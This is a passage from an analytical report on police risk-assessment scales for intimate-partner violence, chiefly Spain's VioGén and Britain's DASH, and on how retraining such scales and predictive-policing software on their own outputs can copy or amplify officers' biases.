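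The result was VPR4.0, a 39-item form that replaced the old one in September 2016. According to Eticas, its weights were based on the cases of 3,907 women who had reported violence in autumn 2015. The developers followed these cases until the end of April 2016 and gave more weight to items that were more common in cases where the police recorded new violence.

They then doubled the weights of 12 items that experts associated with killings, including extreme jealousy, death threats, the woman's wish to end the relationship and her fear that the man might kill her. They also set the weight for a mental disorder in the man at 3. Expert beliefs entered the scale directly in this step, without passing through officers' records.

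The developers chose the cut-offs partly so that few dangerous cases would be rated at the lowest level, and partly to match the number of women at each level to the resources available to protect them. A shortage of officers could therefore influence the cut-offs when the ministry next revises them. Until then they stay fixed, so Eticas goes too far in concluding that budget cuts would directly reduce women's chances of protection.

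The follow-up form, VPER4.0, has a more serious problem. Eticas reports that its developers compared the first assessments after a new incident with the first routine reassessments. An officer who fills in the form because a man has attacked again already knows the outcome, and may be more willing to tick jealousy or threats than an officer making a routine check. The weights may therefore partly reflect what officers expect to find after a new attack. The comparison also tests whether the form can recognise an attack that has just happened, which is easier than predicting one.

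The ministry next studied 7,147 reports from October and November 2016 and followed the cases for a year. Officers had already scored the cases with VPR4.0 and protected the women based on the scores. The researchers recalculated the weight of every item to see whether it had changed, so they were checking the scale on records it had helped to create. They found VPR4.0 stable, and their work led to the 35-item VPR5.0, which police began using in March 2019.

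*Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy figures for VPR5.0 and for the H-Scale, a separate homicide-risk scale that the ministry introduced at the same time. Several of these researchers worked for the ministry.

| Form | Cases used | Outcome | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPR4.0 | 3,907 reports from autumn 2015 | New violence by April 2016 | Weighting the items raised the AUC by about 0.02 |
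| VPR5.0 | Based on the check of 7,147 reports from autumn 2016 | New violence within a year | AUC 0.64, sensitivity 82%, specificity 34% |
| H-Scale | 159 killings and 2,000 non-fatal reports | Killing by a partner or former partner | AUC 0.80, sensitivity 84%, specificity 60% |

In Spain, the police record new violence within a year in about 15% of cases. Out of 1,000 women, VPR5.0 would flag about 123 of the 150 whose partners attacked again and miss 27. It would also flag about 561 of the other 850. These figures come from women under police protection, so some of the 561 may have been in real danger.

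The ministry's researchers knew about this problem, but no published account of these revisions describes separating the effects of earlier scores and protection from the underlying danger. González Álvarez and colleagues list as a limitation that police act on a high score to prevent the violence it predicts, and they expected more repeat violence where protection had been weaker. López-Ossorio and colleagues add that protection produces some apparent false positives. Neither work reports weights or accuracy figures that correct for this.

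The stable weights are therefore hard to interpret. The scores may have had little effect on the records, or the violence that police prevented in high-risk cases may have roughly balanced the extra violence they discovered there. A 2021 study cited by Eticas points out that, for legal and ethical reasons, nobody can leave a control group of women unprotected. The corrections that researchers used on the Manchester data didn't need such a group, but they did need other strong assumptions.

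### A separate scale for killings

VPR5.0 predicted killings barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54 and a margin of error that included 0.5. López-Ossorio and colleagues therefore compared 159 women killed by partners or former partners between 2006 and 2018 with women who had reported non-fatal violence in late 2016. They kept the 13 VPR5.0 items that were significantly more common in the killings and weighted each by its odds ratio.

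A man who has threatened suicide (8.087) and has money or work problems (6.324) scores 14.411, above the high-risk cut-off of 12.883. A man who is jealous (1.507, the smallest weight) and controlling (1.725) but has none of the other 11 features scores 3.232, the highest score that still counts as low. If the H-Scale indicates more danger than VPR5.0, the system can raise the level automatically. It also adds a note to some files recommending that the court order a further forensic assessment, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025).

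The H-Scale avoids some of the distortion from protection. Only 27.6% of the 159 women had ever reported the man, so in most cases the police had no chance to prevent the killing. But this created a different problem, because the forms were not all filled in the same way. For the roughly 115 women who had never reported, trained professionals filled in the form after the killing, using information from teams that review such deaths. For the comparison group, officers filled it in while taking an ordinary report.

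The odds that a form recorded the woman's belief that the man could kill her were less than a seventh as high for the killings as for the other reports, perhaps because nobody could ask the dead women. The H-Scale gave this item no weight, although experts had doubled its weight in VPR4.0. But murder investigators probably find out much more about a man's debts than an officer taking a statement does, which could help explain the large weight for money and work problems. Officers create the same kind of difference in the records when they question victims more thoroughly in severe cases, but here the developers built it into the comparison.

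The accuracy figures are also probably too high. The researchers chose the items and calculated the weights using all 159 killings. They then split the same killings between a development sample and a validation sample, so the validation sample contained new non-fatal cases but no new killings.

Killings were also far more common in that sample, at about 10%, than among women who report violence. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, told AlgorithmWatch that about one in 10,000 women is killed after reporting. At that rate, 10 of every 100,000 women who report would be killed. With its published sensitivity and specificity, the H-Scale would rate about 8 of those 10 as medium or high risk, along with about 40,000 other women. Only about one in 4,800 of the women rated medium or high would be killed, compared with the 19% that the researchers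 report for their sample. Giving all of them extra protection may still be worthwhile if it takes few resources.

### Why officers kept the automatic level

A 2014 study by Jorge Zurita, who is also listed as a contributor to the ministry's book, found that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. Eticas takes this as evidence that officers defer to the system, even though the decision is officially theirs. It also cites a 2020 study suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. If Eticas is right, most levels come from the form alone, and officers' doubts rarely reach the records.

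González Álvarez and colleagues describe the same figure as agreement. This is plausible too, because the score summarises answers the officer has just entered, so an officer who ticked few danger signs will rarely be surprised by a low level. The form is also meant to cover most of what officers would consider without it.

There are two other reasons why we can't tell from the 95% figure what officers thought. If officers could not lower the level when Zurita collected the data, those who thought it was too high would have counted as agreeing. Officers can also change the level without overriding it, by changing their answers. González Álvarez and colleagues found that the proportions of women at each risk level in routine reassessments with VPER4.0 differed somewhat from what the developers had expected. They attribute this to specialised officers using the system according to their own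 judgement and experience. I suspect that some of these officers know which answers lead to which level, although the researchers don't say so directly.

Overrides that prevent attacks can lead later versions of the scale to underestimate risk. Suppose that 1,000 women have identical low-scoring forms, and that 40 of them would be attacked again without extra protection. Officers recognise 30 of the 40 and raise their level, and protection prevents 20 attacks. The records now show 20 attacks among the 1,000 women, or 2%, although the rate without extra protection would have been 4%. A developer who uses only the answers and the recorded violence will conclude that low scores are safer than they are. If the officers had deferred to the system, the records would have shown the scale's mistake more clearly, but 20 more women would have been attacked.

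The developer could avoid this by using officers' overrides as data. If 5% of the more than 7.1 million assessments up to January 2025 involved an override, there would be about 350,000 overrides, many with the officer's reasons. Researchers could check whether officers tended to raise the risk level in cases with particular features, and what later happened to those women. The published accounts of the revisions don't mention this analysis.

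### What happens during the interview

González Álvarez and colleagues write that the automatic formula is supposed to reduce subjectivity among the system's tens of thousands of users. But it can't remove the officer effect, because that comes from the answers fed into the formula. According to the 2025 protocol, the system's accuracy depends on the quality of its data, and the first assessment strongly influences later ones.

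Farías Pereira (2024), in *The relevance of the data collection process in the VioGén system*, considers cases where a woman can't give a full account, perhaps because she is in shock or doesn't know what the officer needs to hear. Farías Pereira argues that missing information may then count as low risk, since the scale adds nothing for a danger sign that nobody has recorded. Or the officer may fill the gaps using stereotypes about how a real victim behaves. Farías Pereira also warns that officers who think of violence as normal in some cultures may take it less seriously among people from those cultures. That would make foreign women's cases look less dangerous, whereas the foreign-origin item on the Basque scale makes them look more dangerous.

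These are reasonable hypotheses, but Farías Pereira did not examine any forms. Her evidence about the interviews comes from an audit by Eticas, which spoke to 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021 and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described a problem with the form or the interview, and 35% did not know their risk level. One immigrant woman said police in one city refused to take her report and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers took her report and the system rated her as high risk. If she had given up after the first attempt, the records would not have included her case.

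Eticas contacted the women through a network of survivors run by the Ana Bella Foundation, its partner in the audit. Women with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part, and Eticas says the results can't be generalised. The interviews show that such problems occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Eticas also tried to measure VioGén's errors from public court data, because the ministry did not give it access to the system's own data. It found 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported their killer, and counted the 71 who had no protection order as VioGén's false negatives. But protection orders are issued by judges, who may refuse one to a woman with a high score or grant one to a woman with a low score. The figure therefore describes the whole system of police and courts, not the scale.

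The audit's most striking result has the same weakness. Of the 100 women with children, 48 had a protection order, compared with 6 of the 21 without children. Eticas concludes that VioGén systematically gave women without children lower scores. The difference in protection orders has a chi-squared value of about 2.7, below the usual threshold, so it could easily be chance. Eticas's conclusion might still be worth checking in the ministry's data, which contain the actual scores.

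### Deaths after low ratings

Of the 15 women killed in 2014 by men they had reported, 14 had been rated low risk or "not appreciated", then the lowest level. AlgorithmWatch takes these numbers from an internal document of the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges. The document was leaked to the newspaper El Mundo.

Almost everybody had such a low rating. At the end of 2015, 94% of the 52,005 active cases were at the two lowest levels, according to figures that Eticas collected. If the proportions were similar in 2014, the women who were killed had low ratings about as often as the other women did, so the ratings did not separate the two groups. That would fit the AUC of 0.54 that researchers later found for VPR5.0. Protection may also have saved some women with higher ratings, in which case the scale was better than these deaths suggest.

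The ministry's researchers, López-Ossorio and colleagues, reject the idea that such deaths show the assessments failed. They say the forms in most of these cases contained too few danger signs to warn of a killing, and they consider killings a partly different phenomenon from repeat violence. The ministry's guide for officers, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), describes an assessment as an estimate of probability that helps with decisions, not as a prediction of the future.

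The researchers are right that killings are so rare that any scale will miss some. But a form may show few danger signs either because there were few or because the officer found few, and the researchers' argument covers only the first possibility. For the woman, how often the police check on her matters more than whether the score is a prediction or an estimate.

The ministry's 2025 protocol, which introduced the current version, VioGén-2, abolished the "not appreciated" risk level, partly because some women at that level went on to suffer serious attacks. Cases that would have been at that level now count as at least low risk. According to the protocol, the system does not use machine learning and its cut-offs do not change as it operates. A feedback loop could therefore change the scale only when the ministry revises it, although the scores affect the records every day.

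By November 2026, VioGén had 106,992 active cases (Elia, 2026, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*). In March, the regional government of Madrid had asked for a review because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low-risk rating (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). It asked again in October, pointing out that only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). Four deaths are too few to conclude much about the scale, and the 1% figure doesn't show that the other 99% of cases are rated wrongly. Spain's coordinating prosecutor for violence against women considers VioGén-2 a "good" tool (Bolaños, 2026, *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*).

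*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry is preparing another protocol, with new risk factors based on an analysis of dozens of killings and attempted killings. The next government will have to put it into practice. Killings are a better label than repeat incidents because few killings go unrecorded. But if the new factors come from murder investigations and the comparison cases come from ordinary police interviews, the new form could have the same problem as the H-Scale.

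## What happens when a scale is retrained on its own results

The Spanish ministry revised VioGén using cases that earlier versions had already scored. Such a revision may copy officers' mistakes or make them bigger, depending on how much the old scale affected the new records.

The invented trait predicts nothing, but it shows a gap of 12 percentage points on the forms (27% of severe cases against 15% of the others) because officers ask about it unequally. A developer who trusts the forms gives the trait some weight in the scale. Officers then use the scale and fill in new forms, and the developer retrains the scale on those forms.

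### A simple formula for the loop

Let g(now) be the gap in the records behind the current scale, and g(next) the gap in the records that officers produce while using it. The simplest assumption is a straight line:

g(next) = a + k × g(now)

Officers' own unequal questioning produces a gap, a, of 12. The scale adds a share, k, of the old gap by influencing which questions officers ask and which cases they class as severe.

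| | First records | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = −0.5 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 8 |
| k = 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| k = 0.5 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 | 24 |
| k = 1 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With k = 0, the scale copies the officers' mistake without adding to it. With k = 0.5, the second gap is 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 18 and the third is 12 + 0.5 × 18 = 21. Each increase is half the previous one, so the gap levels off where g = a + k × g, which gives g = a / (1 − k) = 24.

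With k = 1 the formula has no such resting point, and without a limit the gap would grow by 12 points with each retraining. But the gap can't exceed 30 points, because 30% of the people in severe cases have the trait and officers can't record it in fewer than 0% of the other cases. If k is above 0.6, the gap eventually reaches this limit.

Officers would produce a gap of 24 if they asked about the trait in 95% of severe cases and 15% of the others. The odds of a recorded "yes" would then be about eight times as high in severe cases as in the others, up from about twice as high at the start.

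All these numbers are invented. None of the studies of DASH, the EPV or VioGén measures k, and the real relationship may not be a straight line.

### What k means in practice

The value of k depends on how much weight the developer gives for a gap and how much that weight changes what officers record. Suppose the developer gives one point for every 12 percentage points of gap. Suppose each point on the form then adds 6 percentage points to the next gap, because officers press harder for an answer to a heavily weighted question when a case worries them. Then k is 6/12, or 0.5.

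If either effect is missing, the gap can't keep growing. The first EPV gave every item one point regardless of its gap, so a larger gap couldn't increase an item's weight. Including jealousy on the form might still have made officers ask about it more unevenly, but that would have widened the gap only once.

A fixed script that makes all officers ask every question in the same way would set a to zero and remove the part of k that comes from questioning. The score could still affect the labels, for example if officers watch high-scoring men more closely and discover more of their offences. If that kept k at 0.5, the gap would halve with each retraining, from 12 to 6 to 3. If k were 1, the gap would stay at 12, even though officers now questioned everyone the same way.

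Labels can also push the gap above its ceiling of 30. If closer watching moves more men with the trait into the severe group, more than 30% of that group will really have it.

Successful protection can make k negative, because it keeps some men with the trait out of the next severe group. With k = −0.5, the gap swings up and down and settles at 8 rather than zero, because the officers keep questioning people unequally. A real scale probably has some effects that raise k and others that lower it. In Manchester the high-risk grade had no detectable effect on violence, so prevention probably did little to lower k there.

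### The general theory of models that change their own data

Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy it describes. Some predictions fulfil themselves, as when a website predicts that people will like a video and therefore shows it prominently. Others defeat themselves, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app showed it as clear. Self-fulfilling predictions correspond to a positive k and self-defeating ones to a negative k.

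In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the idea into machine learning and proved that repeated retraining settles on a final model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the model's training, and γ how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from its best fit. The ratio εβ/γ plays the same role as k. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ, just as the distance to 24 in the example falls from 12 to 6 to 3.

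The final model is "performatively stable", meaning that it fits the data produced by its own use better than any alternative would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers, because the new data never give a reason to change them. A developer who retrained the invented scale at a gap of 24 would get 24 again and could reasonably report that the weights were stable. This is another reason the stable weights of VPR4.0 are hard to interpret.

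Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies retraining when a model's influence is strong. He uses the same basic formula as above, in which the next prediction is a fixed part that doesn't depend on the model, plus a multiple of the current prediction. He calls the fixed part the stable signal and proves that retraining, with suitable damping, moves towards it however strong the feedback is. For example, if a click depends 90% on how a website ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

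This is less reassuring for police records, because the part that doesn't depend on the scale includes officers' habits as well as real danger. In the invented example, that part is entirely habit, so retraining would settle on the habit.

Damping means shrinking the gaps measured in the data before using them to set the weights. If a developer halved every measured gap, a k of 1 would act like a k of 0.5, and the gap in the records would level off at 24 instead of reaching the ceiling. The weights of real danger signs would shrink too, but their order would stay the same if the feedback were equally strong for all of them, which it probably isn't. Suppose jealousy and recent separation both start with a gap of 12, but k is 0.5 for jealousy and 0 for separation, which depends less on the officer's judgment. Retraining would take jealousy to 24 and leave separation at 12. Hardt's formulas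 for uneven feedback allow for this kind of distortion.

Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback, k, from three successive versions of a model. If their gaps are 12, 18 and 21, k is (21 − 18) / (18 − 12) = 0.5, and a is 18 − 0.5 × 12 = 12. The method fails if a or k changes between versions, which could happen if the force gave its officers a new training course. It also needs a lot of data. With 269 severe cases and 812 others, as in the first Basque sample, chance typically shifts a gap of 12 by about 3 points, as much as the difference between 18 and 21.

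These results assume that the developer sees the outcome in every case. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can give a model the wrong weights when some outcomes are unseen, even if the model changes nothing in the world. In a simple version of their example, every loan applicant would repay, but a lender accepts only those with a certain feature, who make up a tenth of applicants. The records then contain only people who have the feature and repaid. Retraining on them gives the feature the largest weight the model allows, while the full data would give it none.

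The 2010 revision of the Basque scale had a related weakness because its designers used only fully completed forms. Valdrighi and colleagues address the problem of unseen cases by assuming the worst plausible outcome for each one and using similar cases from earlier rounds to narrow the range of plausible outcomes. In a simulated lending market, this gave results close to those of retraining on complete data. But the developer has to know how much outcomes can differ between similar people, and can't learn this from the accepted cases alone.

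### Simulated patrols in Oakland

The best-known demonstration of a feedback loop in policing, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold police forces daily forecasts of where crime would happen. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each one raises the expected rate nearby for a while.

To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a computer-generated population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But in the police data, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

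They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Because these patrols were hypothetical and didn't change the records, this part of the study shows the algorithm copying patterns already in the records.

To study amplification, Lum and Isaac raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and included the extra crimes in the data used for later days' predictions. The algorithm then predicted that crime was more and more concentrated in the areas it had already chosen.

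One objection was that many people don't take drugs at home, so a map of where users live could be wrong. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop doesn't depend on that map. This is correct, but the loop does depend on the assumption that patrols find 20% more crime where they go, and that figure wasn't measured. The simulation shows what follows if patrols find more crime where they go, but it can't show how much more they find.

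### Why patrols run away in the urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Imagine a police officer who patrols one of two neighbourhoods each day, and an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day works like this:

1. Draw a ball at random. Red sends the officer to A and black to B.
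2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Even if both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle at an even mix. Its long-run mix depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final mix is equally likely.

If the rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets practically all the patrols. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The right division of patrols would be 47.6% for A and 52.4% for B. Starting from an even split, 47.6% of new balls are red. But as red balls become rarer, the officer visits A less often, and once A's share of the urn is 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, so A's share keeps falling. In effect, the crime rate counts twice, because it determines both how often a visit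 finds a crime and, through earlier finds, how often the officer visits.

This can take a very long time. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would need about three trillion black balls before A's share fell to 10%. It happens faster when the neighbourhoods differ more or when the software uses only recent data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an urn in which each ball also had a 1% chance of being removed each round, which imitates software that uses only recent crimes. Over 1,000 days, the share of patrols sent to the neighbourhood with the higher estimated crime rate moved towards 100%, although the estimated rates justified only 56.7%.

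Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop, because people call the police from A even on days when the officer is in B. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the error entirely, but their formula suggests that the remaining error can be small. If reports and discoveries count equally, B's share in the 10% and 11% example settles at 53.6% instead of the correct 52.4%. The busier of the two Oakland neighbourhoods gets about 60% instead of 56.7%. These figures assume that the public reports crime at its true rate everywhere, which is unrealistic, as the Bogotá simulation by Akpinar and colleagues illustrates.

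### The proposed correction

Ensign and colleagues suggest drawing a second ball whenever the officer discovers a crime, and adding a ball for that crime only if the two drawn balls have different colours. The more often patrols visit a neighbourhood, the smaller the share of its discovered crimes that add a ball to the urn.

Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, with a 10% chance of finding a crime each day. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule discards 90% of the crimes in A and 10% of those in B. That leaves nine in each, which is correct because the two areas have the same crime rate. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. Crimes reported by the public don't need this correction, so the rule keeps them all.

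A police force could apply this rule to software it can't inspect, because the rule only filters the data going in. Ensign and colleagues tested it with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years. The predictions from filtered data varied around the correct rates, while those from unfiltered data swung widely and didn't settle on them. They warn that the rule may fail if discovered or reported crimes don't follow the true rates.

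### A loop that can change direction

The loop may be less steady in a real city than in the urn model. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore and updated the patrols every day. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two simpler methods that map where past crimes cluster, one using a month of records and the other at least a year. They ran each method in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any crimes.

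Patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the long-memory map. A longer memory also slows the loop in the formula. If the developer of the invented scale pooled all the cases collected so far, with k = 0.5 and equal batches, the gaps in successive batches would be 12, 18, 19.5 and 20.25 instead of 12, 18, 21 and 22.5, but they would still approach 24.

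The direction of the drift depended on which crimes PredPol's algorithm used. With only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes they shifted towards white ones in most settings. In some settings the racial gap shrank for a while because police attention was moving from one group to the other. The formula can also produce a gap that shrinks temporarily. With a = 12 and k = 0.5, a gap of −10 becomes 7 and then 15.5, so a developer who looked only at the first two numbers might think that retraining was removing the bias.

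Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's crime records as complete and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so their simulation can't show how inaccurate those records are.

### One person scored many times

A loop can also form without retraining, if a person's earlier scores affect later ones. Laufer (2020) also models this with an urn, in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*. Each person has an urn that starts with one ball for high risk and one for low risk. Each assessment draws a ball and returns it with m extra balls of the same kind. The extra balls stand for the consequences of the decision, such as a curfew that makes someone lose a job and worsens their next assessment.

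With m = 0.1, one high-risk result raises the chance of the next from 50% to 52%, and most people stay fairly near 50%. With m = 10, the same result raises the chance to 92%. People who started out identical drift to opposite extremes, and in the long run about four in five have a chance of a high-risk result below 10% or above 90%. Testing the scale's accuracy at a single point in time would not reveal this drift.

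*Beyond Validity* (Laufer, 2021), an unpublished draft, uses the same model to compare an old bias with a continuing one. If one group only starts with a higher risk level, the average difference between the groups stays the same, but if every assessment pushes one group up and the other down by a weight of just 0.01, the groups move apart.

On average, this is the same formula as before, with a = 1 percentage point and k = 0.99. The groups differ by about 10 points after 10 assessments, 22 after 25 and 63 after 100. VioGén can schedule about 25 reassessments in 180 days for a woman who stays at high risk, so that many steps is plausible, although nobody has measured a push of this kind in VioGén.

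Laufer also looked for real effects in 2011 Philadelphia court records. After adjusting for criminal history and the seriousness of the offence, each extra day of a prison sentence was associated with 0.13 more days of new sentences within two years of release. Judges may have given longer sentences to people who seemed dangerous for reasons missing from the records, so this is weak evidence that the first sentence caused the later ones.

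### From patrols to questionnaires

The patrol models and a risk scale share a central problem, which is that their data depend on where officers direct their attention. Officers don't discover crimes in neighbourhoods they don't patrol, just as they don't record a "yes" to questions they don't ask. Semsar and colleagues add that officers may be more alert in an area marked as risky, so the prediction could change what they notice as well as where they go. A high score or a heavily weighted question might similarly change what an officer notices in an interview.

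The patrol software updates every day, so an error has 365 chances a year to grow, while the Basque police have had one documented change of weights, about three years after the scale came into use. A few revisions could still matter, since with k = 0.5 the gap moves half the remaining distance to its final value each time, but those revisions could take decades.

In the urn model, sending an officer to one neighbourhood means not sending that officer to the other. In an interview, an officer can ask about both jealousy and weapons, though a hurried one may skip a question. Partner-violence cases also usually begin when someone calls the police, which makes them more like the reported crimes that weaken the loop. But the answers on the form are closer to discovered crimes, because an officer has to ask questions to get them.

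The urn model and the Oakland and Baltimore simulations also leave out prevention, since their patrols find crimes but never stop any. This is a serious omission for a scale meant to protect people.

A faulty questionnaire could do more harm than PredPol's algorithm in one respect. In PredPol, a neighbourhood's crime records mainly affect the forecast for that neighbourhood. On a questionnaire, each item's weight applies to everyone the police assess, so after retraining, unequal questioning in one set of cases changes the scores of people those officers never met.

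Ensign and colleagues' correction would work for a questionnaire if the developer knew how often officers asked each question. In the invented example, officers asked in 90% of severe cases, so dividing the recorded 27% by 90% gives 30%. For the other cases, dividing 15% by 50% also gives 30%, so the false gap disappears. The developer can't do this calculation from forms on which officers enter "no" for questions they never asked, because those forms don't show how often they asked. Even if the developer knew the rates, the correction would go wrong if officers asked about jealousy mainly when they had already noticed signs of it, because jealousy would then be more common in the cases where they asked than in those where they didn't.

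## Does retraining copy officers' beliefs or correct them

In the invented example, retraining kept a worthless trait in the scale because officers influenced both the answers on the form and the label that sorted cases into severe and mild. A developer who uses later violence as the label can get a very different result from the same forms.

With the same figures, officers might instead ask about the trait in 90% of the cases they rate high risk and 50% of the others. The Manchester officers gave a high-risk rating to about 11% of the cases where serious violence followed and 8% of the others. At those rates, officers would record the trait in 16.3% of the cases with later violence and 16.0% of the rest. The false gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to less than half a point, and a developer would probably drop the item.

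The gap nearly disappears because the officers were so bad at predicting violence. If they had correctly predicted which cases would turn violent, they would have asked about the trait much more often in those cases, and the 12-point gap would return. Fitting a scale to later outcomes therefore corrects officers' beliefs best when those beliefs have little to do with real danger.

### Questions that lost their weight

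Real data show this kind of correction. In *Dashing Hopes?*, Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) took 41,570 partner cases from a large British metropolitan force and checked whether the police had charged someone with a violent or sexual crime against the same victim within a year, counting only crimes at least as serious as assault with injury. Officers' ratings depended most on whether the victim said she was frightened and whether she said the abuse was getting worse. A statistical model fitted to the later crimes needed only 12 of the 27 DASH questions, and those 12 did not include the questions about fear and worsening abuse.

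Fear may still be relevant. The model includes a question about whether the abuse is happening more often, which probably overlaps a lot with the question about whether it is getting worse. A woman may also have good reason to fear things that rarely lead to a charge, such as constant surveillance.

Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020) fitted a similar model to the Manchester data in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*. With the other answers and the officer's rating held constant, a "yes" on threats to kill lowered the odds of later serious violence by about 15%, while a "yes" on alcohol or similar problems raised them by about 45%. A scale with these weights would reverse two of the officers' main errors.

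The researchers also looked at each question separately and found that a "yes" to any of them, including the one on threats to kill, was associated with more later violence. The threats question gets a negative weight only when the model takes the other answers into account. A developer who tested the questions one at a time, as the EPV's designers did in 2006, would have seen threats to kill as a danger sign. Whether retraining corrects the officers' mistake therefore depends on the method as well as the label.

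The officers' judgement also had some predictive value in the same model. The odds of later serious violence were about a third higher when officers gave a high-risk rating, even after the model accounted for all the answers on the form.

### How many more cases the models caught

Grogger and colleagues trained their models on 90% of the couples and tested them on the other 10%, who accounted for 16,203 calls. Of these calls, 1,917 were followed by a recorded violent repeat. They mainly used random forests, in which many decision trees each classify a case and the majority classification is used. One forest used the DASH answers and the officer's rating. Another used only police records from the previous two years, such as earlier domestic abuse calls and crimes.

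The researchers also set how much more heavily the models weighted a miss than a false alarm. The main version allowed about ten false alarms for every miss.

| | Calls flagged as high risk | Repeats caught | Repeats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 1,380 | 215 | 1,702 |
| Forest on DASH answers, misses weighted heavily | 8,166 | 1,283 | 634 |
| Forest on police records, misses weighted heavily | 7,314 | 1,330 | 587 |
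| Forest on DASH answers, flagging roughly as often as officers | 1,040 | 243 | 1,674 |
| Forest on police records, flagging roughly as often as officers | 1,388 | 456 | 1,461 |

The model reduced missed repeats from 1,702 to 634 by flagging half of all calls. Flagging the same number at random would have missed about 950, which is 70% of the improvement. When the forest on DASH answers flagged roughly as often as the officers, it missed only 28 fewer repeats than they did, or about 3% of the original drop. This comparison slightly disadvantages the forest because it flagged fewer calls than the officers. A simpler model that flagged 1,238 calls missed 82 fewer repeats than the officers, or about 8% of its own drop.

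About 22% of the improvement remains for the forest on police records. With almost the same number of flags, the forest caught 456 repeats and officers caught 215. This comparison is most useful to a force that can't protect more women than it does now. The AUC figures are consistent with it, at 0.515 for the officers, 0.611 for the forest on DASH answers and 0.665 for the forest on police records.

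A force with enough staff could flag many more cases without machine learning by lowering the cut-off of any scale. Grogger and colleagues suggest using the model to rank incoming calls and then applying a more precise test to those it flags. They tried a model based on the DASH answers for this second test, but it flagged very few calls.

In *Dashing Hopes?*, the gain from the DASH answers was also small. The AUC was 0.544 for officers' ratings and 0.596 for the model. Turner and colleagues estimate that, with the same number of high-risk ratings, the model would have identified about 40 more of the roughly 1,800 serious cases in a year.

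Three years later, *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022) added up to ten years of police records and some census data. The AUC for partner cases rose to 0.748. Removing all DASH-related variables lowered the AUC by only 0.0001. When the model flagged as many cases as officers did, about 4%, it identified 19.1% of the victims who later suffered serious harm, compared with 3.7% for the officers.

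If the answers add nothing, a force could remove them from the calculation, and officers' uneven questioning would no longer affect the score. But the answers may add nothing only because officers collect them badly. DASH asks whether the man has been in trouble with the police, and when Turner and colleagues checked this against the force's own records, the records contradicted 52% of the "no" answers. Their early results also suggested that officers who predicted better had recorded answers more closely related to later harm. In similar work with Spanish police data, the researchers found that the questionnaire did much better than DASH and that pregnancy was the most useful item.

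### Old habits in the new data

Using police records instead of the officer's opinion removes one source of error but may add another, because the records depend on who calls the police. Turner and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of victims had not reported the abuse.

Suppose 2,000 women have each just called the police. All of them were attacked once before, and 30% will be attacked again. Half of the women report 60% of attacks, and the other half report 20%. Of the 800 women with an earlier report on file, 120 (15%) will have a recorded repeat attack. Of the 1,200 without an earlier report, 120 (10%) will have one. A model trained on these records would rate women with an earlier report as 1.5 times as likely to be attacked again, although all the women face the same risk, because it would have learned partly who calls the police.

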